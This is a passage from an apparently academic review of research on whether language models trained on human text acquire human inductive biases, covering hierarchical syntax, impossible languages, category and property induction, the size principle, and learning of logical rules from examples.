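When the unpretrained networks got the answer wrong, they had almost always followed the linear rule. But these networks had one layer and the pretrained models had twelve, so Mueller and colleagues also scrambled the weights of the pretrained models and trained them on the same tasks. None of the scrambled networks moved the right word more than 50% of the time. They didn't follow the linear rule consistently either, perhaps because networks of that size need many more examples to learn a stable rule. This makes them an imperfect control, but their results make it unlikely that depth alone produced the hierarchical preference.

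A harder problem is that the pretrained models were trained on English text and might have memorized the form of English questions. Mueller and colleagues searched about 118 million sentences of mT5's training text for statements next to their matching questions. They found 13 suitable pairs, all of which fitted both rules, and estimated that all of mT5's English text contained only about two pairs that distinguish the rules. However, a question can be informative without its matching statement. For example, "Has the company that hasn't paid its taxes closed?" is evidence of where the auxiliaries go in such questions. Mueller and colleagues accept that their models had probably seen questions with this structure.

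Their experiment with mT5 in German is better evidence that the preference extends beyond familiar sentences. They trained the model to make English sentences passive but only to copy German ones. When they gave it German sentences to make passive, it moved the right noun phrase to the front but otherwise followed the English steps, leaving the verb in the wrong place and the case endings unchanged. It could hardly have copied such sentences from German text. The model seems to have learned from the English examples to move the object, wherever it appears in the sentence, and applied that step to German.

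### Speech to children

A model trained on human language doesn't always acquire the hierarchical preference. Yedetore and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on 8.5 million words from CHILDES, a collection of recorded conversations with children. That is near the low end of the 10 to 33 million words that American children hear by age three. The networks learned to predict this speech well and passed many other grammar tests. But given six versions of a question, the LSTMs favoured a version based entirely on hierarchical structure only 26% of the time, and the transformers 27%.

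Yedetore and colleagues then trained networks to turn statements into questions, using 10,870 pairs from the same recordings. The networks produced the right first word almost every time on ordinary sentences, but when the two rules disagreed, they followed the linear rule more often than the hierarchical one. Pretraining on the whole collection made the LSTMs follow the hierarchical rule slightly more often and the transformers less often. Some choices fitted neither rule. With certain pairs of auxiliaries, a network usually put the same word first wherever it appeared in the statement.

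These results are compatible with those of Mueller and colleagues, whose models were pretrained on far more text, of a different kind. Sentences in Wikipedia average about 25 words, compared with five in the North American part of CHILDES. Since the studies also used different networks and tests, they don't establish whether the amount of text or its complexity explains the difference in results. They do show that exposure to human language alone is not enough for an ordinary network to acquire the human preference for hierarchical rules.

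Children can also see what people are talking about. In *Does Vision Accelerate Hierarchical Generalization in Neural Language Learners?*, Kuribayashi and Baldwin (2023) tested whether sight helps a network learn which noun a verb agrees with. For "a cat with glasses walks", a picture could show that the cat, not the glasses, is walking. They trained networks on almost 350,000 captions of real images, paired with either the images or visual noise, and the images made little difference. Simple drawings of coloured shapes did help, especially early in training. Pictures may therefore help only when a learner can already tell which parts the words describe.

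### Simplicity or particular sentences

*Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024), by Ahuja and colleagues, investigates why transformers without pretraining sometimes learn the hierarchical rule. Earlier experiments had found that these transformers can switch to it if training continues long after they answer every training example correctly. Ahuja and colleagues found that transformers trained to predict every word of both the statement and the question adopted the hierarchical rule more reliably than those trained only to produce the question.

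Ahuja and colleagues argue that the hierarchical rule can belong to the simplest grammar for the whole dataset, assuming that shorter grammars have higher prior probability. A grammar with phrases can define a noun phrase once and use it as a subject, as an object or inside another clause, while a grammar based on word order has to describe many of those sequences separately. The linear rule is easy to state for questions alone, but a network that must predict all the sentences may do better with phrases. In their experiments, transformers tended to generalize hierarchically on datasets for which a hierarchical grammar was the simpler explanation. On this account, the preference comes from a general bias towards simplicity, and human text matters only because a hierarchical grammar describes it more simply.

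Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, attribute the preference to centre-embedded sentences in the data, in which a clause interrupts the main clause, as in "The keys that unlock the cabinet are here". A network that matched the verb to the nearest noun would choose "is" instead of "are". Qin and colleagues trained small transformers to form questions and copy statements, and varied which statements the networks copied. They repeated each condition with 50 random starting points. None of the networks trained without centre-embedded statements learned the hierarchical rule, while those that copied only such statements strongly favoured it.

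Training on mixtures of sentences gave unstable results. Every network answered the ordinary test questions perfectly, but the same mixture could lead to the hierarchical rule from one starting point and the linear rule from another. Other runs switched back and forth. Qin and colleagues measured this instability by checking accuracy every 2,000 steps and averaging the size of the changes. Runs that stabilized ended near 100% or 0% accuracy on sentences that distinguish the two rules. Networks trained on too few sentence structures memorized particular patterns instead of learning either rule.

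The two explanations are partly compatible, because centre-embedded sentences may be why a hierarchical grammar is simpler. Qin and colleagues argue that a tree is a more efficient way to track subjects and verbs in such sentences. But simplicity alone cannot explain why networks of the same design learn opposite rules from the same data. Pretrained models such as T5 usually come from a single pretraining run, so their preferences may depend partly on chance.

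The importance of centre embedding could also help explain why pretraining on web text and on speech to children gives different results. In the web text that Mueller and colleagues sampled, roughly one sentence in 220 contained an auxiliary and had a relative clause in its subject. Five-word sentences have little room for such clauses. Nobody has yet shown that this accounts for the CHILDES results. The transformers that Qin and colleagues trained also had a vocabulary of only 72 words.

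### Impossible languages and the dispute with generative linguists

Researchers have studied the architecture's contribution by training networks on "impossible languages", whose rules appear in no known human language. In 2024, Kallini and colleagues trained networks with the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on English and on altered versions of it, such as one with part of each sentence reversed. The networks learned English more easily than any of the impossible versions. They started with random weights, so this advantage came from their architecture and training method rather than from biases absorbed from earlier human text.

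Futrell and Mahowald (2026) defend this experiment, which they helped write up, in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, a reply to critics of one of their earlier articles. They argue that transformers have soft biases that make some languages harder to learn without ruling them out. One example is information locality, the tendency for words that help predict each other to be close together. In their view, language models are evidence against the idea that learning a language requires strict biases that apply only to language, but not against innate biases in people. They add that people in one experiment learned an impossible version of Italian about as well as real Italian, so a model that learns impossible languages can still be informative about human learning.

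Generative linguists, who explain grammar partly by inborn principles, draw a different conclusion. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Ziv, Lan, Katzir and colleagues, 2026) extended Kallini and colleagues' method to Italian, Russian and Hebrew. It compared perplexity, a measure of how badly a network predicts new text, and found that networks predicted some impossible languages better than real ones.

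| Change to each sentence | What Ziv and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Reverse everything after a random point | Harder than the original in English, Italian and Russian |
| Reverse the whole sentence | Easier than the original in Italian |
| Swap the first and third words | Easier than the original in all four languages |
| Put a marker three words after each verb instead of directly after it | The changed versions of Italian and Russian were easier than English with the marker directly after the verb |

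Comparisons between languages are weak evidence because perplexity also depends on the texts and vocabularies. The result for swapped words is stronger evidence because it compares versions of the same texts in each language. Swaps at fixed positions may be easy for a transformer to learn, but that wouldn't explain why the altered version is easier than the original. Ziv and colleagues acknowledge that ease of learning is only one influence on which languages exist.

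Ziv and colleagues also tested eight models on rarer constructions. English speakers accept "Who did you say loves Sue?" but not "Who did you say that loves Sue?" Seven of the models, trained on between 8.6 million and about 8 billion tokens, usually preferred the ungrammatical option. The exception was a version of Meta's Llama trained on about 9 trillion tokens, which they equate to more than 800,000 years of a child's exposure to language. Their test compares the probabilities of two different words in the same position, so the results may partly reflect how common those words are. They conclude that current models give linguists no reason to change their theories.

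The dispute is mostly about how children learn, not about what a network prefers after pretraining. But Ziv and colleagues also doubt that current training methods produce hierarchical notions at all, while Futrell and Mahowald cite experiments that found hierarchical structure inside models and altered it to see how the output changed. Mueller and colleagues' results on English questions and passives support Futrell and Mahowald, because the pretrained models in that study consistently distinguished nested structure from word order.

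Pretraining can supply a useful bias even when no person wrote the data. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2023), in *Injecting structural hints*, pretrained networks on a billion tokens of artificial brackets and then trained them on English, Japanese and Basque. In one set of brackets, pairs could nest or sit side by side but never cross, while in another they could cross. Both sets helped the networks learn the human languages better than random tokens or simple repetition did, but the crossing brackets helped more. Adding just 1% of crossing brackets to the nested ones also improved the results. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky measured how well the networks predicted text, not which rule they chose from ambiguous examples, so the results don't show whether brackets could replace human text as a source of the hierarchical preference.

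### Invented languages learned from a prompt

Two studies from 2025 compared people with language models that learned invented languages in context. Both used post-trained models, so neither isolates the effect of pretraining.

Ma and Xu (2025), in *Implicit In-Context Learning*, repeated three classic psychology experiments with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini, a model trained to reason step by step. In the first, learners saw nine invented nouns, some with the plural ending "-ka" and the others each with its own ending. They then formed plurals of new nouns. The table shows how often they used "-ka".

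| Learner | Five nouns with "-ka", four exceptions | Three nouns with "-ka", six exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 92% | 17% |
| Adults | 65% | 52% |
| o3-mini | 76% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 5% |

The nouns with "-ka" were also the most frequent, so the ending appeared on about 76% of the plurals in the first version of the language and 59% in the second. Adults and o3-mini roughly matched these proportions. Children treated "-ka" as a rule when most nouns took it and mostly avoided it otherwise. GPT-4o also responded strongly to how many nouns took "-ka", but used the ending much less than children did in the first version. Children and adults generalize differently here, so they don't share a single bias that a model could inherit.

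In the second experiment, learners had to learn word order and which words could go together. People quickly learned the order but struggled with the pairings. GPT-4o accepted only about 60% of the correct sentences, and o3-mini accepted almost none. In many runs, o3-mini later described checking each sentence for an exact match with one it had seen. In the third experiment, learners judged strings of letters from two artificial grammars and received feedback after each answer. Both models improved with practice and did better on the simpler grammar, as people had. Feedback may have helped, since the other experiments gave none. Ma and Xu ran each model at most 15 times per condition, so these comparisons are suggestive at best.

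In *Shaping Shared Languages*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) let learners change the language as they used it. The learners started with random names for pictures that varied in shape, colour and number. They then played a game in which one partner named a picture and the other had to pick it out. The study used 15 pairs of people, 15 simulated pairs of Llama 3 70B and 15 mixed pairs. All three groups managed to communicate, but the models' names were longer than the people's and had a more fixed order of parts. The models also used one name for several pictures more often. About 62% of their names were unique, compared with 84% of the people's.

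The languages of mixed pairs were closer to those of people in the length and variety of their names. Kouwenhoven and colleagues take this as a sign that the model adapted more readily than its human partners. People had to remember the names, while the model had the other names in its prompt throughout the game. This difference may explain part of the contrast between the human and model languages.

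## Categories: how far models extend a property or a word

Someone who learns that robins have sesamoid bones will probably expect sparrows to have them too, but will be much less sure about whales. Psychologists use the term *property induction* for judging which other things share a property that one thing has. The property could belong to any group that includes robins, such as all birds, all animals or just robins and whales, so people's answers show which groups they find natural. Experimenters choose properties that participants know nothing about, such as having sesamoid bones, or write "property P", so that participants can't answer from memory.

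### GPT-3, GPT-4 and people

*Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (Han, Ransom and colleagues, 2023) compared 110 people with two older OpenAI models, GPT-3 and an early version of GPT-4. For each question, the people and models judged which of two arguments was stronger. The 792 pairs of arguments covered mammals, birds and vehicles, and tested eleven patterns that psychologists had described in 1990. The table gives an example of each of six patterns and shows whether the people and each model reliably preferred the argument on the left.

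| Supposedly stronger argument | Supposedly weaker argument | People | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robins and blue jays have it, so sparrows do | Robins and blue jays have it, so geese do | Yes | No | Yes |
| Robins have it, so all birds do | Penguins have it, so all birds do | Yes | No | Yes, except for mammals |
| Blue jays and falcons have it, so all birds do | Blue jays and falcons have it, so all animals do | Yes | No | Yes |
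| Sparrows, eagles and hawks have it, so all birds do | Sparrows and eagles have it, so all birds do | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hippos and hamsters have it, so all mammals do | Hippos and rhinos have it, so all mammals do | No | No | Yes, except for vehicles |
| Flies have it, so bees do | Flies and orangutans have it, so bees do | Yes, except for mammals | Preferred the other | Preferred the other |

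GPT-3's answers often depended on superficial features, such as which argument came first. GPT-4 did much better, although Han and colleagues tried four prompts on it and reported the best. In the hippo and hamster case, GPT-4's answer matched the 1990 findings, but the new participants' answers did not. The effect may have been described in GPT-4's training data, but the model could also have reached the same answer by reasoning, because varied examples are better evidence.

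The last row shows the clearest difference between GPT-4 and people. Hearing that orangutans also have a property makes people less confident that bees have it, apparently because they assume that whoever chose the examples was trying to help. A helpful person would have no reason to mention orangutans if only insects had the property. GPT-4's written reasoning often relied on the idea that an extra example strengthens any conclusion.

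In a second experiment, 610 people rated single arguments from 0 to 100. When the conclusion was about one kind of animal or vehicle, GPT-4's ratings matched people's nearly as well as those of a psychological model designed for the task. But when the argument went from one kind of mammal to all mammals, GPT-4's ratings did not correlate with people's, and GPT-3's matched them better. Han and colleagues suspect that post-training had taught GPT-4 to stay close to established facts. Their experiment can't confirm this, because the two models differ in many other ways.

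### Categories that exist only in the training text

Tests with real animals can't easily show where such judgments come from, because a model's training text mentions robins and sparrows together many times and may also describe experiments like these. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems by inventing eight entities, with names such as "bisder" and "ruper", and adding facts about them to the training text of real models.

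The eight entities formed a tree with three levels. All eight shared two invented properties, each group of four shared two more, and each pair within a group shared another two. Two entities therefore had six properties in common if they were a pair, four if they were in the same group but not a pair, and two if they were in different groups. The text never mentioned the groups and contained only sentences such as "It is known that bisder gruffles deakly."

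Bisder also had an extra property that the text never attributed to its partner, ruper. Each of the six entities outside this pair had an extra property of its own. If the model had learned the grouping, it should expect ruper to have bisder's extra property more than anyone else's. Sobotka and colleagues measure this with the *induction advantage*:

advantage = average over f of [log p(P | f(E)) − average over i of log p(Cᵢ | f(E))]

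Here E is ruper, P is bisder's extra property, the Cᵢ are the other six extra properties, and f is one of twelve sentence templates, ten of which never appeared in training. A value of zero means that the model gives P no higher probability for ruper than it gives the others. With natural logarithms, a value of 0.7 means that it gives P about twice the probability of a typical one of the others. The competing properties begin with the same verb and end in adverbs of the same length in tokens, so a difference in wording is unlikely to explain the result.

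Sobotka and colleagues used Pythia and OLMo 2, two families of openly released models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They resumed pretraining from saved copies of the models and, for 5,000 steps, mixed the invented facts into ordinary text from the original training data, at about 2 to 4% of the tokens. They trained the models only to predict the next token.

The models gave the highest probability to facts they had seen, a lower probability to ruper having bisder's extra property, and the lowest to ruper having an extra property from another pair. When the researchers removed the shared properties and kept only the extra ones, the difference between the two lower probabilities disappeared. The models must therefore have used the shared properties to learn which entities belonged together. The researchers also clustered one OLMo 2 model's internal representations of the eight names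 and recovered the entire tree. The same method failed on the model before it was given the invented facts.

Several further experiments varied the conditions:

- **Earlier pretraining.** With a few exceptions, the advantage was larger in models that had read more ordinary text before they met the invented facts.
- **Model size.** With the same amount of invented text, larger models had a smaller advantage.
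- **Forgetting.** Once the invented facts stopped appearing, the models lost both the facts and the grouping within a few hundred steps.
- **A conflicting taxonomy.** Some models went on to learn a second tree that put the same names into different groups. The old grouping faded, but these models learned the new one less well than models that had never seen the first.

The result for earlier pretraining bears most directly on transfer. The starting points ranged from an untrained network, which serves as the control, to a fully pretrained one. The result suggests that pretraining on ordinary text makes a network better at extending new properties along a grouping, even when the text is unrelated to the things in question. It doesn't show that people had to write the text, because none of the networks began with artificial data such as the brackets that helped with grammar.

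Sobotka and colleagues suggest that larger models generalized less because they can store each fact separately, whereas a smaller model saves capacity by grouping the entities. To support this, they found that larger Pythia models memorized the facts sooner and were slower to generalize. But developers usually give larger models more data, and the experiment didn't vary size and data together.

The invented facts were also far more concentrated than rare facts in real text, since they appeared in every training batch. When the researchers spread them more thinly, the models failed to learn even the facts themselves. But in one check with much larger batches, where the facts made up only about 0.1% of the tokens, the models still extended properties along the grouping, though more slowly.

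### Whether human text supplies human categories

The researchers randomly reassigned names to places in the tree for each repetition, so the names themselves didn't favour any grouping. The models learned whatever grouping the facts implied. This suggests that a model trained on ordinary text describing many properties shared by robins and sparrows will probably extend a new property from one to the other. It also partly answers the objection that a field guide records only conclusions, because enough conclusions together imply a grouping.

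Categories learned in this way can also act as an inductive bias. In another experiment, Sobotka and colleagues trained models on the shared properties alone and introduced the extra ones only in a prompt. The models still extended these new properties within pairs. The bias was easy to override. When the prompt included a few repetitions of facts that implied a different grouping, the models followed that grouping instead.

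By the same reasoning, text that groups things arbitrarily should teach a model arbitrary categories. If every book reported that things whose names begin with B share dozens of properties, a model trained on those books would probably extend a new property from bats to bricks. Real writers mostly describe a world in which bats and bricks have little in common, which limits what they can say, but they still choose what to mention. If people who counted whales as fish wrote more about fins and swimming than about milk, a model could learn their grouping from accurate but selective text. Goodman's entrenchment also depends on what people have chosen to talk about.

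It is unclear how far this inference extends. Each taxonomy in the experiment was a tree, and networks may learn trees more easily than groups that overlap or change with the date. The experiment also tested only odd groups of things, not odd properties like grue. One could repeat it with overlapping groups while keeping the number of shared properties the same. If models learned those groups less readily, that would show a preference that came from the network or its earlier pretraining rather than from the invented facts.

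Extending properties among similar things may not be specifically human. In earlier mathematical work, which Sobotka and colleagues set out to test in language models, Saxe and colleagues studied much simpler networks that learned from tables of things and their properties. Those networks also came to represent things as more alike when they belonged to the same narrow category. Neural networks in general may therefore have this tendency, and language models may learn from human text which things are similar.

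Colour naming can test whether training on human text gives models human categories. In *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2025) had 39 models name 330 colours, presented as numbers or, for models that accept images, as coloured squares. Many models divided the colours quite differently from English speakers, despite being trained on enormous amounts of English. Two Google models, Gemini 2.0 and the largest Gemma 3, came close to the English pattern. In one OLMo 2 model whose training they could follow, agreement with English rose only slightly during pretraining, and most of the improvement came afterwards. Post-training may therefore account for much of the similarity between an assistant's colour categories and human ones.

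Imel and Zaslavsky also tested models with iterated learning, starting from invented colour words assigned at random. As in the earlier experiment with people, the words gradually came to resemble the colour terms of real languages. They also became more efficient, conveying more about a colour for the amount of information a speaker has to encode. Only Gemini 2.0 produced the same range of simple and detailed systems as people had, while the other models settled on simple ones.

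The words were invented, so the models could not have been repeating English. Imel and Zaslavsky conclude that the models have a human-like bias towards efficient categories. But the colour encoding may have contributed to this result, because similar colours tend to have similar numbers. Any learner that groups nearby numbers would produce fairly tidy categories, even without training on human text.

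### Knowing when a property stops applying

People also know when a category's usual properties don't apply. Airplanes are fast, and so are red airplanes, but an airplane with broken engines is not. *LECAT* (Mun, Sap and Elazar, 2026) tested this knowledge in twelve Pythia and OLMo 3 models that had no post-training. It used 199 pairs of a category and a property, including ordinary facts (lemons are yellow) and stereotypes about nationality and gender.

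For each pair, they compared the probability a model gave the property after different openings. Based on research about human categories, they reasoned that "fast" should be most likely after "airplanes with strong engines are". It should be about equally likely after "airplanes are" and "red airplanes are", less likely after "airplanes with broken engines are", and least likely after "slow airplanes are". The table shows how often the models put neighbouring items in this order, across all pairs. Guessing would give about 50%.

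| Expected order, using airplanes as the example | How often models followed it |
|---|---|
| "Airplanes" at least about as high as "red airplanes" | 71% in the smallest Pythia model, rising to 95.5% in two larger ones |
| "Airplanes with strong engines" above "airplanes" | 82% in the smallest Pythia model, falling to about 50% in the largest models |
| "Red airplanes" above "airplanes with broken engines" | 45–58%, depending on the model |
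| "Airplanes with broken engines" above "slow airplanes" | 10–24%, depending on the model |

Larger models were therefore better at ignoring irrelevant details such as colour, but no better at adjusting to relevant ones. The last row is too far below 50% to be explained by guessing. Perhaps the word "slow" makes speed the topic and so makes "fast" more likely, even in a sentence that contradicts itself. If so, the measure partly reflects what a sentence is about, as well as what the model has learned about airplanes. However, the measure agreed closely with another model's judgments of longer passages that the tested models wrote.

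Mun and colleagues then searched the training text for an explanation. Plain statements of a property seemed to be associated with less flexible knowledge, but most of the correlations were weak. For "blueberries" and "rich in antioxidants", one of the lowest-scoring pairs, 67% of the sampled excerpts simply stated the fact, compared with about 1% for a typical pair.

To test the explanation directly, they trained a small model of 68 million weights from scratch on children's stories with two invented facts added, that "valins" are poor and "pezzdens" are fast. When the stories only repeated these facts, adding an irrelevant detail to a statement left the model's rating of it about the same or lower 90% of the time. But details that should have strengthened the statement raised its rating only 3% of the time. When the stories described circumstances in which a property did or didn't apply,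 the first figure fell to 35% and the second rose to 62%. A mixture of all kinds of stories worked best overall, though the model still put only 51% of comparisons in the expected order.

This evidence is limited to two invented facts and one small model, but it suggests how a model could learn a human category from text without learning the limits humans place on it. Reference books often state a rule and leave out exceptions that readers can supply for themselves, such as that an airplane with broken engines is slow. A model that has mostly read the rule without its exceptions may reproduce it accurately but still apply it too widely.

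### Suspicious coincidences

People's reaction to the orangutan depends on an assumption about why someone chose the examples, and such an assumption can also determine how far people extend a rule. Suppose a computer program produces whole numbers up to 100 by a hidden rule, and its first three outputs are 2, 16 and 4. All are even and all are powers of two. Most people favour powers of two, because three even numbers picked at random would rarely all be powers of two.

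Tenenbaum, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, put this into Bayesian terms. If a rule h covers |h| numbers and the program picks among them at random, each one has probability 1/|h|. The likelihood of n examples that all fit the rule is therefore

P(examples | h) = (1/|h|)ⁿ

A rule's likelihood is zero if any example breaks it. When several rules fit, the examples favour the one that covers the fewest cases, and more strongly with each new example. This is called the *size principle*. Leaving out 1, there are six powers of two up to 100 (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64) and 50 even numbers. After three examples that fit both rules, the likelihoods favour powers of two by (50/6)³, or about 579 to 1. The table shows how these odds grow if the two rules start out equally probable and no others are possible.

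| Numbers seen | Odds of powers of two over even numbers | Probability that 12 also fits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.3 to 1 | 11% |
| 2, 16 | 69 to 1 | 1.4% |
| 2, 16, 4 | 579 to 1 | 0.17% |

Unlike the emeralds, these numbers are more likely under one rule than another, but the size principle still needs a sensible prior. A rule that covers only 2, 4 and 16 is even narrower than powers of two, so the size principle favours it by (6/3)³, or 8 to 1. People hardly consider such a rule, or one like "all powers of two except 32". Their preference for powers of two combines the size principle with a prior against gerrymandered groups.

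The principle also depends on where the examples come from. If a user typed in 2, 16 and 4 and the program only confirmed that each one fitted, instead of producing the numbers itself, every rule that includes all three would have a likelihood of 1, and the smaller rule would gain no advantage.

Tenenbaum tested eight people on a similar number game. After seeing only the number 16, they gave most other numbers fairly similar ratings. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they accepted powers of two and rejected nearly everything else. People extended words in much the same way. Those who saw one toy dalmatian called a "blicket" extended the word according to similarity, while those who saw three toy dalmatians soon restricted it to dalmatians.

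Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, looked for the same narrowing in five post-trained models. They used number-game answers from 606 people and added a version with cities, without human answers. Frankfurt and Marseille, for example, could suggest either European cities or cities in the northern hemisphere. The results depended heavily on the prompt.

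| Prompt | What the models did |
|---|---|
| The examples and the question alone | Mostly no better than random answers or always answering yes. GPT-4o improved slightly with three or four examples |
| Two similar questions first, with answers that named a shared property | GPT-4o came to favour the narrowest rule. Several other models often did not |
| A list of properties for each number or city | GPT-4o closely matched people on numbers. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B improved mainly on cities, and Gemma 2 9B showed no clear pattern |

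With the plain prompt, Llama 3 8B answered yes to 85% of the number questions, while people did so for 24%. GPT-4o identified the properties of numbers almost perfectly when the researchers asked about them directly, so ignorance of those properties doesn't explain its weak result. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that a model can behave as people do once the possible rules are in its context.

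But the researchers chose those rules. Their list for 64 included "even" and "a power of 2", but no contrived properties. The prompt therefore supplied much of the human prior, and the model only had to find the narrowest property that the examples shared. The prompt with two worked questions also contained answers it could imitate. These experiments are evidence that GPT-4o could apply the size principle with help, but not that it had learned the whole human preference from human text.

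All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models usually reason before answering and can list possible rules themselves, so they may do better with the plain prompt. Yes-or-no questions may also be a poor way to detect what pretraining contributes. In a list that begins with Austin, Dallas and Houston, the next city is more likely to be San Antonio than Boston, and next-word training rewards a model for learning this. It might be better to take a model without post-training, give it a list of names from an invented taxonomy, and check whether it continues with names from the narrowest group that fits.

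## Logical and causal rules: which rule models infer from examples

Suppose a learner hears that a small blue rectangle and a medium green triangle are "wudsy", but a large blue circle is not. The word could mean "not large", "not a circle" or "small or green", for example, and the learner needs to see more labeled objects to tell which. Psychologists use this task to study which combinations of "and", "or" and "not" people try first. It also suits language models because they can't recall the meaning of an invented word from their training text.

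### Learning what "wudsy" means

In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) gave the task to ten language models, reusing the materials and human answers from a 2016 experiment by Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman. The objects vary in size, colour and shape and come in sets of one to five. A learner labels every object in a set, sees the right answers and moves on to the next set, for 25 sets (about 75 objects). People saw pictures, while the models read descriptions such as "large green circle". About 22 people worked through each list.

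Of the 112 rules, 34 are propositional, meaning that a learner needs to look only at the object itself, as in "blue or small". The other 78 require quantifiers such as "every" and "some" because whether an object is wudsy depends on the rest of its set, as in "the only blue object" or "the same colour as a triangle". The table shows accuracy on the last quarter of the objects, by which time learners had seen most of the evidence.

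| Learner | All rules | Propositional rules | Quantifier rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.835 | 0.932 | 0.792 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.840 | 0.969 | 0.784 |
| GPT-4 | 0.813 | 0.987 | 0.737 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.794 | 0.916 | 0.740 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.716 | 0.829 | 0.666 |

Gemma-7B, a small Google model, matched people without any post-training. Llama 2 also did better before post-training than after, which suggests that pretraining alone can produce this ability. However, the comparison slightly favours the models without post-training, because their prompts showed each object's label before asking about the next object, while people and chat models saw the labels only at the end of the set.

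Few simple rules still fit after 60 labelled objects, so learners with different biases can reach similar accuracy. Loo and colleagues therefore also examined the rules GPT-4 stated and the mistakes Gemma-7B made along the way.

### The rules GPT-4 stated

They asked GPT-4 to describe its current rule before labelling each new set. A model can give a plausible explanation that has nothing to do with how it reached an answer, so they translated the descriptions into code and compared the code's labels with GPT-4's. For propositional rules, the two agreed on 96.3% of objects.

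They compared these rules with those of a *language-of-thought model*, a Bayesian model that learns concepts by combining logical symbols and gives shorter combinations a higher prior probability. The model also allows for lapses. With probability α it follows its rule h, and otherwise it guesses "wudsy" with a fixed probability β:

P(wudsy | object) = α × h(object) + (1 − α) × β

Here h(object) is 1 if the rule includes the object and 0 if it doesn't. Piantadosi and colleagues chose α and β to fit the human answers. The table shows some of the rules that GPT-4 and the language-of-thought model had reached by the end of a list.

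| True rule | GPT-4's rule | Labels that GPT-4's rule got right | Language-of-thought model's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle or blue | Blue, or a yellow or green circle | 100% | Circle or blue |
| Blue or small | Small triangle or small rectangle | 70% | Blue or small |
| Circle or blue, but not both | Large green circle or medium yellow circle | 71% | Circle if and only if yellow or green |
| Same colour as another object in the set | Large circle, medium triangle, or small circle that isn't green | 39% | Same colour as an object of a different size or shape |

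GPT-4's final rule was equivalent to the true one for 44.1% of the propositional rules, compared with 82.4% for the language-of-thought model. For quantifier rules, the figures were 0% and 22.7%. GPT-4 rarely mentioned other objects in the set. In a sample of 16 quantifier rules, only 4.4% of its descriptions did so in a way that needed a quantifier. It usually listed features of objects that had turned out to fit the rule and joined them with "or". On a small scale, these lists resemble gerrymandered predicates built by joining descriptions of past cases.

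People may also avoid quantifiers. Loo and colleagues point out that the language-of-thought model fits human answers less well on quantifier rules than on propositional ones, as we would expect if they did. Piantadosi and colleagues had asked their participants to describe their rules, but the descriptions were too vague to settle the matter. At least one rule counts against the suggestion, because people became highly accurate at picking out objects of the same colour as another object in the set, which they could not have done with a fixed list of colours, sizes and shapes.

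GPT-4's stated rules are also an imperfect guide to how it works when it isn't asked to state one. Asking it to state a rule lowered its late accuracy from 0.987 to 0.934 on propositional rules and from 0.737 to 0.687 on other rules.

### What tuning on human answers added

A learner's mistakes are better evidence of its preferences than its final accuracy is. If most people wrongly call the fortieth object wudsy, they have probably settled on the same wrong rule, and a model with the same preferences should make the same mistake. To measure this, Loo and colleagues compared the probability that the model gave to "wudsy" for each object with the proportion of people who chose it. They report R², the square of the correlation, which is the share of the variation in human answers that the model explains.

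Before any tuning, Gemma-7B explained about 48%. The researchers then fine-tuned two versions of it, adjusting about 2% of the weights in each. They trained one on the correct labels and the other on human answers, so that if 70% of people had called an object wudsy, the model learned to give "wudsy" a probability of 70%. They tested both versions on lists not used for tuning.

| Version of Gemma-7B | Variation in human answers explained |
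|---|---|
| Not tuned | About 48% |
| Tuned on correct labels | 57.6% |
| Tuned on human answers | 84.8% |

The version tuned on human answers fitted people better than the language-of-thought model, which had also been fitted to human answers. Loo and colleagues conclude that language models should be taken seriously as models of human logical thought.

The lower figures are more informative about transfer. Tuning on correct labels raised accuracy to 0.927, well above that of people, but brought the answers only slightly closer to theirs. About three quarters of the improvement from 48% to 84.8% appeared only after training on human answers to the same task, so pretraining on human text had not supplied that part of the human pattern in usable form. Even the 48% is too high a measure of what pretraining supplied, because any two learners who master the easy rules will agree on many objects.

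To check whether tuning had only taught the model how people respond to each particular rule, Loo and colleagues tuned another copy on 92 of the rules and tested it on the other 20. It fitted human answers to those 20 about as well as the copy tuned on all 112. But the 20 rules shared parts with the 92. For example, a model that has seen human answers for "circle or blue, but not both" has some guidance on "circle or not blue, but not both".

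Tuning on the original rules, however, made almost no difference to the model's answers on two rules with an unfamiliar part. One rule made an object wudsy if it had the majority colour in its set, and the other if it had the minority colour. When Loo and colleagues added the minority rule to the tuning data, the fit on the majority rule rose only from 0 to 0.22.

They suspect that tuning mostly changed how readily the model used concepts it already had. The model did well at the task before tuning, and afterwards it still performed near chance on some rules that people learn, such as "same colour as another object". If they are right, pretraining gave the model many of the concepts people build rules from, but not people's preferences among combinations of those concepts. Warstadt and colleagues found a similar gap in grammar, where models could detect a feature long before they used it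 to generalize. The experiment also lacks an unpretrained control, so it can't show how much pretraining contributed to the 84.8%.

### Preferring the simpler rule

Models clearly seem to share the human bias toward simple rules. In 2000 the psychologist Jacob Feldman found that people find a concept harder to learn the longer its shortest logical formula is. Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld (2024), in *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, looked for the same pattern in language models, using an invented word for a quantity. A prompt might state that there are 15 apples, that Alice has 10 of them, and that she therefore has "bnik" of the apples. After twenty examples, with the word applying in half of them, the model had to judge whether it applied in a new case.

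They measured a concept's complexity by counting the operators in its shortest description. "Less than 5" has one operator, while "between 5 and 10" has three, because it combines "more than 5" and "less than 10" with "and". They discarded any concept that was identical or nearly identical to a simpler one. As the number of operators rose from one to five, average accuracy fell from 83% to 66% for Gemma 2 9B and from 90% to 74% for Qwen2 72B. Two other models showed the same trend.

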